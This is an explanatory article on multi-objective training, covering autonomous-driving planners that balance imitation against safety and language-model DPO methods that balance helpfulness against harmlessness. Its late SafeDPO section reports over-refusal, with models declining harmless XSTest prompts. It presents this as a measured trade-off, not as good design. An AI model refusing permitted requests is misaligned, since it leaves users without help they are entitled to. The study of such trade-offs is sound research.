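MGDA stops where no small step improves both losses. Every Pareto-optimal point has this property, but so do some other points. MGDA also gives the developer no say in the compromise, a limitation that *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) aims to remove. In the van example x never changes, so a planner keeps whatever extra room it starts with, whether ten centimetres or forty. A planner that already copies the human exactly would not change at all, because any extra room would worsen its imitation loss. This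 makes MGDA a poor fit for a policy that has just finished imitation learning.

Yu and colleagues proposed gradient surgery, or PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, it subtracts from each the part that opposes the other:

g₁ becomes g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²)·g₂

and likewise for g₂, using the original g₁. It then adds the two results. For the planner, the imitation gradient changes from (1, 1) to about (0.29, 1.18) and the safety gradient from (−4, 1) to (−2.5, 2.5). Their sum is about (−2.2, 3.7). A small step against it lowers both losses and, unlike MGDA, also gives the van more room.

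Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients alone do no harm, since following the average gradient still reduces the total loss. They expect problems when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply, because a step then improves the dominant task less than expected from the gradients and damages the other more. On a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, reinforcement learning with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70 per cent of the fifty in the larger one. A single policy trained without PCGrad learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set.

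PCGrad can also stall. Its convergence proof for two convex losses allows it to stop wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the van example, that means anywhere between x = 0 and x = 5 once the wobble has gone. Yu and colleagues argue that the noise of training on small batches makes this unlikely. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its behaviour hard to analyse in general.

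Researchers disagree about whether such methods beat well-chosen weights. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and compared five specialised methods, including MGDA and PCGrad, with simple weights. Every method's results fell on the same trade-off front as those from simple weights. Calculating a separate gradient for each task also cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained with simple weights at roughly the slower speed, did better on both languages.

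Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, likewise found that a plain sum of losses with standard regularisation matched or beat the specialised methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. On a real dataset, however, Hu and colleagues used specialised methods to find balanced solutions that weighted sums missed, so the theoretical gap can matter in practice. Still, a developer who wants to combine imitation and safety has good reason to try a weighted sum first.

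### DriveDPO's combined target

Shang and colleagues did so in the first stage of DriveDPO, which comes before any preference training. In each training scene, every one of the 8,192 anchor trajectories gets two numbers. Sim measures likeness to the human trajectory. It is e raised to the power of minus the distance between the two, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all anchors. The other number is the anchor's PDMS. Together they define a target probability:

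target(a) ∝ Sim(a)^0.1 × PDMS(a)^1.0

The policy is then trained to reduce the KL divergence of the target from the policy's distribution. This divergence is an average over the target, so the loss is large when the policy gives little probability to an anchor that the target favours.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, 0.1·log Sim + 1.0·log PDMS. The logarithm matters because it falls steeply near zero, so an anchor with a very low PDMS gets almost no probability, however human it looks. Three invented anchors show the effect of the weights:

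| Anchor | Sim | PDMS | Target with weights 0.1 and 1 | Target with both weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very close to the human path, unsafe | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Close to the human path, safe | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Far from the human path, slightly safer | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The unsafe anchor gets almost no probability under either set of weights, but the balance between the two safe anchors changes. DriveDPO's weights give them nearly the same probability, while equal weights favour the more human-like one by almost four to one.

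With a weight of 0.1, similarity to the human path has a mild influence on an anchor's target probability. Distance alone lowers that probability by a factor of 2.7 when the anchor is about 3.5 metres further from the human path at each of its eight points. A fall in PDMS from 0.95 to 0.35 has the same effect. Similarity to the human path therefore matters mostly when anchors have about the same simulator score.

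Shang and colleagues state that supervising a policy with both imitation and safety signals creates a multi-objective optimisation problem, and give this as a reason for adding preference training afterwards. They cite the MGDA and PCGrad papers but use neither method, and they report no gradient measurements in the main text.

The three anchors can illustrate how to measure the conflict. When a policy fits a target by KL divergence, the gradient for each anchor's score (the number the network turns into a probability) is the current probability minus the target probability. If a policy gives each anchor a probability of one third, fitting Sim alone gives the gradient (−0.17, −0.07, 0.23). Fitting PDMS alone, rescaled to sum to one, gives (0.31, −0.14, −0.17). The inner product of the two gradients is negative, about −0.08, so they conflict, although both would raise the probability of the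 middle anchor. Researchers could run the same check on a real policy across thousands of scenes.

### People, rules, or both

Shang and colleagues tested what each signal contributes. They trained one policy on the human trajectories only, one on PDMS only and one on the combined target. A fourth model used both signals but learned to predict scores for each anchor separately, as several earlier planners do, instead of learning one distribution over all anchors.

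| Training signal | Collisions (NC) | Staying on the road (DAC) | Progress (EP) | Time to collision (TTC) | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both, combined target | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, separate scores | 97.8 | 96.0 | 81.6 | 93.7 | 87.3 |

The policy trained only on the rule-based score, PDMS, has a lower PDMS than the one trained on the combined target. It stays on the road just as well and makes more progress, but it causes more collisions and near misses than either the combined policy or the one that only imitated people. Shang and colleagues explain that a policy that ignores human intent tends to drive aggressively.

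A further reason may be that many anchors in a scene can have almost the same PDMS. In use, the policy has to choose one from its sensor data, without the future positions available to the simulator, so small errors can lead it to choose a dangerous anchor. NAVSIM filters out scenes in which the human drove badly, so the human path narrows the choice to a region known to be safe, and similarity to the human is itself partly a safety signal on this benchmark.

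So the two signals complement each other considerably. The combined policy beats pure imitation on all four component scores in the table, with no sign of a trade-off. The comparison with rules alone does suggest one, since the combined policy's progress score is 1.9 points lower, while its collision score is 2.6 points higher and its time-to-collision score 4.9 points higher.

However, the ablation cannot show how much less human-like the combined policy became, because its columns all measure driving quality, not distance from the human path. The main text also doesn't compare different weights, so we don't know whether 0.1 is a good choice or how much the results depend on it.

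### A trade-off inside the safety score

PDMS is itself a scalarisation, since it combines collisions, progress and comfort into one number. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy directly on this score. The policy is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that writes out a trajectory. After imitation learning, it trained on corrected versions of its own failures and then on a reward.

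For the last stage they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This reinforcement learning method samples a group of outputs for each input and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Sun and colleagues ran it twice from the same starting policy, once with PDMS as the reward and once with a reward of their own:

| Reward | Collisions (NC) | Staying on the road (DAC) | Progress (EP) | Time to collision (TTC) | PDMS |
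|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 98.7 | 96.4 | 82.0 | 95.9 | 88.6 |
| PDMS | 98.2 | 97.8 | 87.2 | 94.9 | 91.1 |
| Layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 87.2 | 95.9 | 91.7 |

Training on PDMS improved the total by 2.5 points, but the collision score fell by 0.5. Over 12,000 test scenes, this drop corresponds to about 60 more scenes with an at-fault collision.

Progress can outweigh a collision that reduces a scene's score to zero because training improves the average over many scenes. If everything else in a scene is perfect, raising progress from 0.82 to 0.872 lifts its score from 0.925 to 0.947. A policy that gained this much in every scene would raise its average score even if it caused a new collision in one scene out of 45.

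The layered reward makes this exchange much more expensive. Let F be 1 if the trajectory causes no collision, stays on the road and passes the time-to-collision check, and 0 otherwise. Let S be a safety score between 0 and 1 that rises with the distance kept from obstacles and the road edge, and with the time before anything goes wrong. Let P be progress. The reward is

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)·S + 0.25·F·P

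Under S, an unsafe trajectory scores between 0 and 1 and a safe one between 2 and 2.75, so an unsafe trajectory cannot outscore a safe one by making more progress. S also distinguishes between trajectories that all fail. If one leaves the road after three seconds and another after one, both get a PDMS of zero, but the later failure can score higher under S, giving the policy a direction for improvement.

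The ranking is strict for single trajectories but not for averages. If S is 0.8 for a safe plan and 0.6 for one that crashes, the same gain in progress would still offset a new collision in about one scene out of 155. That is far fewer collisions than it would offset under PDMS. In the experiment, the policy made the full gain in progress without doing any worse on collisions.

The policy trained with the layered reward matches the PDMS-trained policy on progress and beats it on collisions, road-keeping and time to collision. The PDMS-trained policy was therefore not Pareto-optimal. Its collision score fell because its reward was coarse, not because faster driving requires more collisions.

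Another comparison by Sun and colleagues looks more like a real trade-off. Before adding the layered reward, they corrected the policy's failures with either the human's trajectory from the same scene or a safe trajectory close to the failed one. The final policies scored 91.6 and 91.7 on PDMS, but the one trained on human trajectories scored higher on progress (89.0 against 87.2) and lower on collision avoidance (98.1 against 98.7). Neither policy dominates the other, and the 0.1 difference in PDMS doesn't show which is less likely to crash.

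### Limits instead of weights

A developer may find it easier to say how often a policy may break a rule than to say how many metres of progress a collision is worth. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, build their method, Constrained GRPO, on this idea. It maximises

J − Σ λₖ·(Cₖ − dₖ)

where J is the average reward, Cₖ the share of trajectories that break rule k, dₖ the share that the developer allows, and λₖ a weight that training adjusts. While the policy breaks a rule too often, its λₖ rises and the penalty grows. Once the policy is within the limit, λₖ falls and the reward counts for more.

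Their driving experiment limited at-fault collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction to 1 per cent of trajectories each. The reward covered progress, comfort, time to collision and lane keeping. They tested the policies on a set of difficult scenes from the second version of NAVSIM, which uses an extended PDMS (EPDMS). The figures below are for the real scenes in that set, and the last column gives the average distance from the human path over four seconds.

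| Training | Collisions (NC) | Staying on the road (DAC) | Progress (EP) | EPDMS | Distance from human (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 2.54 |
| GRPO, EPDMS as reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 6.90 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 3.50 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 3.36 |

Unlike the DriveDPO ablation, this table measures both similarity to human driving and safety. Constrained GRPO made the policy much better at staying on the road, but the policy made less progress and ended up about 80 centimetres further from the human path. Neither this policy nor the imitation policy dominates the other, as we would expect if the two objectives compete. But moving away from the human path does not by itself make a policy safer. The policy trained directly on EPDMS ended up almost seven metres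 from that path and caused more collisions than the imitation policy.

Girgis and colleagues attribute that failure to EPDMS multiplying its parts. Any serious violation reduces the reward to zero, so the policy learns little from comparing trajectories that all contain one. Sun and colleagues did improve the total score by training on PDMS directly. Their policy started out much better, on easier scenes where fewer trajectories would have scored zero.

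Weights are hard to choose by hand. The best fixed set put 0.8 of the total weight on staying on the road, yet the policy left the road slightly more often than before. Part of the difficulty is that GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread. If the developer adds up the components first, a component that varies a lot within the group gets more influence than its weight suggests. For example, if two components have equal weights but spreads of 0.4 and 0.1, the first has four times the influence of the second. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each component separately before applying the weights. With the constraints in place, this raised EPDMS from 0.743 to 0.774.

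The limits are targets that the policy can miss. It was supposed to stay on the road in 99 per cent of cases but managed 93 per cent on the test scenes. An older method that combines similar constraints with PPO caused fewer collisions (0.986) and scored higher on synthetic scenes that test recovery from mistakes (0.536 against 0.516), although it made less progress. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the constraints and only partly from this version of GRPO.

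In principle, a limit can also select a compromise that a weighted sum misses. For example, if the imitation loss can be at most 7, B is the safest of the three policies A, B and C that qualify. Constrained GRPO does not fully have this advantage, because it still optimises a weighted sum at any moment. With only those three policies, its weights would swing between values that favour A and values that favour C. Its driving experiment also had no limit on the distance from the human path. A developer who wanted the policy to stay close to human driving would have to add that constraint and choose the maximum distance in metres.

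## How can one preference pair express both objectives?

To express two objectives, a preference pair must combine both criteria into a single judgement of which output is better. Shang and colleagues do this in the second stage of DriveDPO, which they propose as a remedy for the multi-objective problem that their combined target creates. They intend each pair to favour a trajectory that is human-like and safe over one that is human-like but unsafe. How well this works depends on how they choose the two trajectories.

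### Picking the two trajectories

In each training scene, the procedure draws K = 1,024 candidates from the policy's distribution over the 8,192 anchors. The chosen trajectory is always the candidate with the highest probability under the combined target from the first stage, which gives similarity to the human path a weight of 0.1 and PDMS a weight of 1. Shang and colleagues tried three rules for the rejected trajectory:

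- The lowest-score rule rejects the candidate with the lowest probability under the combined target.
- The closest-to-human rule considers only candidates with a PDMS below 0.3 and rejects the one nearest to the human path.
- The closest-to-chosen rule also considers only candidates with a PDMS below 0.3, but rejects the one nearest to the chosen trajectory.

Labelling the pairs needs no new simulation, because the first stage already requires a PDMS for every anchor in every training scene, and sampling an anchor does not change its score. Sampling only determines which anchors a pair can contain.

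With the threshold at 0.3, the two threshold rules reject collisions and departures from the road, but rarely a trajectory that comes dangerously close to another car without touching it. A trajectory that hits a vehicle or leaves the road scores 0. One that hits a barrier loses half its score and normally fails the time-to-collision check too, which leaves it with at most 0.29. But a smooth trajectory whose only fault is a failed time-to-collision check scores (5·EP + 2)/12, which is below 0.3 only if the car covers less than 32 per cent of the reference distance. At 80 per cent, it scores 0.5.

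An easy scene may have no candidate below 0.3. The main text does not cover this case, but the scene presumably yields no pair.

An invented scene shows how the rules differ. A human drives through a gap between two roadwork barriers, rather close to the one on the right. The five candidate paths differ only in how far left or right of the human path they pass, so one number gives each path's position. The combined score, e^(−0.1 × distance from the human path) × PDMS, is proportional to the target probability.

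| Candidate | Position relative to the human | Distance from chosen path (m) | PDMS | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of both barriers | 1.0 m left | 0 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Too close to the right barrier | 0.3 m right | 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Clips the right barrier | 0.6 m right | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Clips the left barrier | 2.0 m left | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Leaves the road | 7.0 m right | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |

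All three rules choose the clear path. The lowest-score rule rejects the path that leaves the road. The closest-to-human rule rejects the one that clips the right barrier, and the closest-to-chosen rule rejects the one that clips the left barrier. The path that passes too close to the right barrier is the nearest to the human's, but no rule rejects it, because its PDMS is above the threshold.

### Why narrow failures make better lessons

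Shang and colleagues explain that the lowest-score rule produces overly simple pairs. In use, the car drives only the policy's most probable anchor, so only mistakes near the top of the distribution matter. With 1,024 draws, however, an anchor with a probability of one in a thousand has a 64 per cent chance of appearing among the candidates. If it scores lowest, the rule will select it as the rejected trajectory, and training will then correct a trajectory that the car would not have driven.

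Suppose the policy gives the path clipping the right barrier a probability of 0.35, the clear path 0.30 and the path off the road 0.001, and the other two share the rest. The car currently hits the right barrier. The network scores each anchor and converts the scores into probabilities. The DPO gradient with respect to those scores raises the chosen anchor's score and lowers the rejected anchor's by the same amount, whatever their probabilities. Let that amount be 0.1.

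If the rejected path is the one off the road, the probability of the clear path rises to 0.32 and that of the path into the right barrier falls only to 0.34, so the car still hits the barrier. If the rejected path is instead the one into the right barrier, an update of the same size raises the clear path to 0.33 and lowers the barrier path to 0.32, so the car drives through the gap.

A second reason is that whatever the two trajectories have in common largely cancels in the DPO gradient. The clear path and the one that clips the right barrier share their speed, general direction and most of their course, so the main difference left for the network to learn from is the distance to the barrier. By contrast, the clear path and the one that leaves the road differ in almost everything, so the network can separate them using something it already learned from imitation, such as roughly where the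 road is.

Researchers who work on language models have not settled on narrow failures, though. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes two opposed practices, one that makes the quality gap between the responses as large as possible and another that keeps the difference minimal. It derives an ideal distribution for rejected responses instead. If the chosen responses come from the reference policy π₀ and training should arrive at a target policy π*, its condition implies that the rejected responses should appear in proportion to

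π₀(y) × (π₀(y) / π*(y))^β

With β = 0.1, the second factor is weak. A response that the target makes a thousand times less probable gets only twice the weight. Rejected responses should therefore mostly be ones that the reference policy often produces, with a slight preference for those that the target would suppress. This favours rejecting the trajectory that hits the barrier over the one that leaves the road because the policy is more likely to produce it, not because it lies near the human path. The derivation doesn't apply exactly to DriveDPO, which takes its chosen trajectory from the top of 1,024 candidates rather than at random.

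*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reached a related conclusion by experiment. Among a language model's own responses, the best ones to reject had a reward about two standard deviations below the mean, and those with lower rewards were less useful. Its practical rule is to reject the lowest-scoring of five random samples and choose the highest-scoring of all n. If rewards followed a normal distribution, the lowest of five would be about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average, and the lowest of 1,024 about 3.2 below. By this standard, DriveDPO's lowest-score rule rejects candidates that score too low. Shang and colleagues could have tested that explanation by rejecting the worst of a few random candidates, without measuring distance.

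### What the ablation found

The policy trained for 30 epochs on the combined target and then for 10 with preference pairs, with β = 0.1 and a new set of candidates for each DPO iteration. Two further terms stayed in the loss throughout the second stage. One is an explicit KL penalty that limits how far the policy drifts, and the other is the first-stage loss. Shang and colleagues compared the three rules on NAVSIM:

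| Rejected trajectory | Collisions (NC) | Staying on the road (DAC) | Progress (EP) | Time to collision (TTC) | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first stage only) | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Lowest score | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Closest to human | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |
| Closest to chosen | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |

In discussing these results, they report gains of 0.9 points for the closest-to-chosen rule and 1.2 points for the closest-to-human rule "compared to the vanilla selection method", meaning the lowest-score rule. Those are actually the gains over no DPO. In the table, the gains over the lowest-score rule are 0.4 and 0.7 points.

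The smaller figures measure the effect of pair selection, because the three rules share a training recipe and differ only in the rejected trajectory. The comparison with no DPO also includes the effect of ten more epochs of training. Based on the comparison among the three rules, careful selection accounts for a little over half of the total gain of 1.2.

In the component scores, the closest-to-human rule helps mainly with progress and staying on the road. The lowest-score rule already brought most of the improvement in collisions and time to collision, but it barely changed how often the car left the road and lowered progress by half a point. Under the closest-to-human rule, progress recovered to slightly above its starting value, and the score for staying on the road rose by 0.8 points, or nearly 100 of the 12,000 test scenes. The closest-to-human rule beat the lowest-score rule on collisions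 by only 0.1 points, about a dozen scenes.

The closest-to-chosen rule did worse than the lowest-score rule on both collisions and time to collision, so its higher total comes from road-keeping and progress. Shang and colleagues conclude that both threshold rules significantly improve safety over the simple one. The evidence for the closest-to-chosen rule is mixed, because it gained 0.7 points for staying on the road but lost 0.3 for collisions and 0.4 for time to collision. They report one figure per rule, with no measure of variation between training runs, so the 0.3-point difference between the two threshold rules is hard to interpret.

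### Where the compromise went

These results support using preference pairs, but they do not show that the pairs removed the conflict between the two objectives, because the weights of the combined target still determine the chosen trajectory. The two safe anchors that the combined target rated almost equally are an example. One is close to the human path and has a PDMS of 0.90, and the other is far from it and has a PDMS of 0.95. At a similarity weight of 0.1, the human-like anchor is slightly ahead and becomes the chosen trajectory, but at any weight below about 0.04 the other anchor is chosen. The first stage gave these anchors probabilities of 0.51 and 0.47, so a small change in the weight would have had a small effect there. A preference pair has only one chosen trajectory, so here the same small change reverses the choice.

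The choice of rejected trajectory also depends on a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the closest-to-human rule would reject the path that passes too close to the right barrier, and training would put more emphasis on keeping a distance. Whoever sets the threshold decides which faults are serious enough to count, and this choice plays much the same role as a weight on safety.

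The two paths in a pair are not always equally similar to the human's either. In the roadworks example, the rejected path is 0.6 metres from the human's and the chosen path is 1 metre away, so the update moves probability away from the more human-like path. That is the right change, but it happens because the labelling rule gave priority to safety.

Shang and colleagues keep the first-stage loss as an auxiliary term in the second stage, although they say this loss creates the multi-objective problem. The second-stage loss is therefore a weighted sum too, and the main text does not give the weights. The auxiliary term can also oppose the preference loss. Among the five candidates, the combined target gives the clear path a probability of 0.48. Once preference training has raised the path's probability above 0.48, the auxiliary term pushes it back down while the DPO loss continues to push it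 up.

The compromise between imitation and safety is now made largely in the labelling, but this has advantages. The developer only has to rank the two paths in a pair, judging the clear path better than the one that hits the barrier. The size of the difference in metres or points no longer affects the update. This avoids one problem of weighted sums, in which the objective with the larger gradient dominates.

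The pairs also concentrate training on the mistakes that matter. Under the first-stage loss, an unsafe anchor with a probability of 2 per cent and a target near zero gets a push of about 0.02, the difference between the two, and this is one of thousands of adjustments in that scene. In a DPO pair with β = 0.1, the same anchor starts with a push of 0.05, and only the chosen anchor is adjusted with it.

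The auxiliary term can raise the probability of good trajectories that are missing from the pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss contains no signal to do this. An anchor with a probability of one in 10,000 has only a 10 per cent chance of appearing among 1,024 candidates, so if a policy trained on human driving gives the safest path in a scene a very low probability, that path will seldom become the chosen trajectory. The first-stage loss scores all 8,192 anchors and can raise the path's probability directly.

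### When two labels disagree

For language models, the two objectives are usually helpfulness and harmlessness, and many datasets label each pair of responses for both. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages. One response gives working instructions, and the other declines and suggests talking to the partner. The first is more helpful to the user and the second is less harmful, so the two labels rank the responses in opposite orders.

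In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found such conflicts in 54 per cent of the pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. In HelpSteer, whose labels cover qualities such as correctness and verbosity, they found conflicts in 12 per cent of pairs with three objectives and 18 per cent with five.

The simplest way to train on both labels is to compute a DPO loss for each and take a weighted sum. Let u be the implicit reward of the more helpful response minus that of the safer one. For a conflicting pair, the sum is

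−w·log σ(u) − (1 − w)·log σ(−u)

where w is the weight on helpfulness. It is lowest at u = log(w/(1 − w)). With equal weights that is zero, so the best thing the policy can do is keep the ratio between the two responses exactly as it was in the reference policy. (Li and colleagues describe the two losses as exact negatives of each other. That cannot be right, since both are always positive, but their gradients do point in opposite directions.)

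Li and colleagues tested the effect by training on equally large sets of pairs in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 per cent were in conflict. The more conflicts there were, the worse the models did on both objectives. At 90 per cent, a method that trains a separate model for each objective and averages their parameters produced results close to those of the model before any preference training. However, removing the conflicts reduced how far the developer could shift the balance between the objectives by changing the objectives' weights.

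Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), combines the objectives in a single loss. It first trains a reward model for one objective, say safety, and then trains the policy on the helpfulness labels with a correction for the difference in safety. Suppose the more helpful response is better by 1 point of helpfulness and worse by 3 points of safety. With equal weights, its implicit reward minus that of the safer response should be 0.5·1 − 0.5·3 = −1, so the policy learns to favour the safer response even though the helpfulness label favours the other one. In theory, MODPO has the same solution as reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards, and the developer still sets the weights.

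Other methods apply the weights when labelling the pairs, much as DriveDPO does when it picks the chosen trajectory. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods, CDPO and CAN, that score each response by its helpfulness minus λ times its harmfulness and build the pairs from those scores. Both need separate models to estimate helpfulness and harmfulness.

### Looking for a response that wins on both

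Li and colleagues took a different route. If neither response in a pair is better on both objectives, a third one might be. Their method, SIPO, tries to find it using the policy itself:

1. Train one model per objective with DPO.
2. For each conflicting pair, generate new responses by mixing the models' predictions in several proportions.
3. Prompt the models to criticise each new response and rewrite it.
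4. Keep a response only if it beats both of the original ones on every objective, as measured by the models' own implicit rewards.
5. Train on pairs in which the new response is the chosen one and each original is rejected.

Li and colleagues call the new responses Pareto-optimal, but they test only whether the responses dominate the two originals, so a still better response might exist. The procedure kept 2,102 new responses from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails examples. Training on them raised the average reward by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness compared with the baseline methods.

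This comes closer to removing the conflict than DriveDPO's pairs do, because a chosen response that is better on both objectives can be preferred without weighting one against the other. The weak point is the filter, which uses implicit rewards to judge newly written text. Lin and colleagues found that implicit rewards are less reliable than a separate reward model on unfamiliar responses. When Li and colleagues scored the retained BeaverTails responses with outside reward models, the responses were considerably less harmful than the originals but, on average, 0.4 points less helpful than the more helpful original. Many therefore did not beat both originals on both objectives.

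For some requests, no dominating response can exist. Nguyen and colleagues note that the most helpful answer to a dangerous prompt is often also the most unsafe. If helpfulness means giving users what they asked for, no response is more helpful than working instructions for reading the partner's messages. SIPO can help when the original responses are needlessly harmful or needlessly unhelpful, which is probably common in data generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. It brought no improvement on pairs without a conflict. Li and colleagues ran only one round of generation, so it is unknown whether repeated rounds would keep producing better responses.

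### Safety as a condition

A developer might also refuse to trade at all. SafeDPO, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, starts from the same KL-penalised reward as DPO and adds the condition that the policy must never produce an unsafe response. Kim and colleagues turn this condition into a reward by leaving the reward of safe responses as it is and setting that of unsafe ones to minus infinity. The closed-form solution behind DPO then applies as before:

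- a safe response gets a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)
- an unsafe response gets a probability of zero.

For example, let the reference policy give an unsafe answer a probability of 0.5, a safe answer 0.2 and a refusal 0.3, with helpfulness rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and let β = 1. Training for helpfulness alone changes the probabilities to 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07. Under the safety condition, they become 0, 0.64 and 0.36. The safe answer remains more likely than the refusal because it is more helpful. The solution exists as long as, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some safe response at least a minimum probability, which is a mild assumption when refusals count as safe.

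To train towards this solution, one needs pairs ordered by the new reward. Nobody has to calculate that reward, because a safe response always beats an unsafe one. A helpfulness label for the pair and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response are enough:

- If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

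Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss, except that SafeDPO can subtract a margin Δ from the implicit reward difference for pairs of a safe and an unsafe response. With Δ = 5, such a pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.99 instead of the usual 0.5, and it falls to 0.5 only when the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by 5. The margin changes how strongly the updates move the policy towards the ideal solution, but not the solution itself, where the reward difference is already infinite.

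The swapped pairs are the counterpart of DriveDPO's narrow failures. In each pair, the rejected response is attractive by one standard and unacceptable by the other, like a trajectory that is close to the human's but hits the barrier. Kim and colleagues' experiments show that such pairs matter a great deal for safety. They trained one model with ordinary DPO after deleting every pair in which the more helpful response was unsafe. The remaining data no longer taught the model to prefer unsafe responses, but it also lacked the pairs that SafeDPO swaps, and the model was far less safe than one trained with SafeDPO.

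The comparison also included Safe RLHF and SACPO. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains separate models of reward and harm and then uses PPO. SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), aligns the model first for helpfulness and then, starting from the result, for safety, each time with a standard method such as DPO. This can work because, in the closed-form solution, the first stage multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), and the second multiplies the result by a similar factor for safety, with β′ in place of β. The product is the same as the solution for one combined reward, in which the ratio of β to β′ sets the weight on safety. A variant called P-SACPO averages the parameters of different models instead of retraining for every balance between helpfulness and safety.

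Kim and colleagues tested all of these on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts resemble dangerous requests, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused fully or partly, and the share of unsafe prompts that it responded to safely.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Safe responses to unsafe prompts (%) |
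|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |
| SACPO | 2.4 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| P-SACPO | 1.2 | 84.5 |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4 | 81.5 |
| DPO, pairs with an unsafe chosen response deleted | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0 | 14.5 |

SafeDPO responded safely to every unsafe prompt, but it refused 31 of the 250 harmless ones, against 6 for SACPO. Neither method dominates the other. The trade-off remains under the strict condition, which fixes the safety end and leads the policy to refuse harmless prompts it cannot distinguish from unsafe ones. SACPO does dominate both Safe RLHF and DPO trained on harmlessness labels, so some of the differences come from better methods rather than a different balance between helpfulness and safety. However, Kim and colleagues used published SACPO models and trained most of the others themselves, so the starting points differ.

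The guarantee of zero probability belongs to the ideal solution, and a trained model only approximates it. On the test questions of the dataset that Kim and colleagues trained on, an automatic scorer judged about 97 per cent of SafeDPO's responses harmless. In a smaller test, five people rated two responses per model to each of 100 questions:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.868 |
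| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

SafeDPO's main practical attraction is that it matched the much more complicated Safe RLHF on both counts. Both methods lost over 40 per cent of the helpfulness score, but GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful model of all. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gives credit for safety even when asked only about helpfulness, which would hide the trade-off that the experiment should measure.

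### The same bargain as a ratio

Nguyen and colleagues, in a preprint of May 2026, replace the absolute ban with a finite penalty C for an unsafe response. Let p be the probability that people find y⁺ more helpful than y⁻, and let s be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The best policy π* then satisfies

π*(y⁺)/π*(y⁻) = π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) × e^(−C(s⁺ − s⁻)/β)

The three factors are the reference policy's probabilities, people's helpfulness preferences, and safety. With a reference ratio of 0.67, a helpfulness preference of 73 per cent, β = 1 and C = 3, the more helpful response should become 1.8 times as probable as the other if both are safe. If only the more helpful one is unsafe, that ratio drops to 0.09. A large enough C makes the safety factor outweigh any difference in helpfulness, which is why SafeDPO can swap the pair.

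Many loss functions can train a policy to match this ratio, and Nguyen and colleagues call the family Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO). SafeDPO is the member that uses the logistic loss, and its margin Δ is the penalty C. Nguyen and colleagues also show that once the labels are in the right order, the penalty changes only a pair's weight, not the direction in which the pair pushes the policy. In SafeDPO that weight cannot exceed 1. They prefer a loss in which it can grow without limit, so that pairs of a safe and an unsafe response keep more influence.

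With the reported settings, C = 30 and a growth parameter of 0.2, the formula gives a safe-against-unsafe pair an initial weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.5 for a pair of two safe responses. Unless the implementation rescales the weights in a way that the formula omits, the cap on the size of each update must be a major reason training stays stable. In any batch with one safe-against-unsafe pair, the other pairs would also have almost no effect.

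Nguyen and colleagues report that BSO beat SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but they tested only models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. A low C left the smaller model unsafe, a C of 40 or more made it less helpful without making it safer, and a growth parameter of 0.6 or more made it worse on both objectives. The developer still has to find the right C by trial, as with the weights in a weighted sum.

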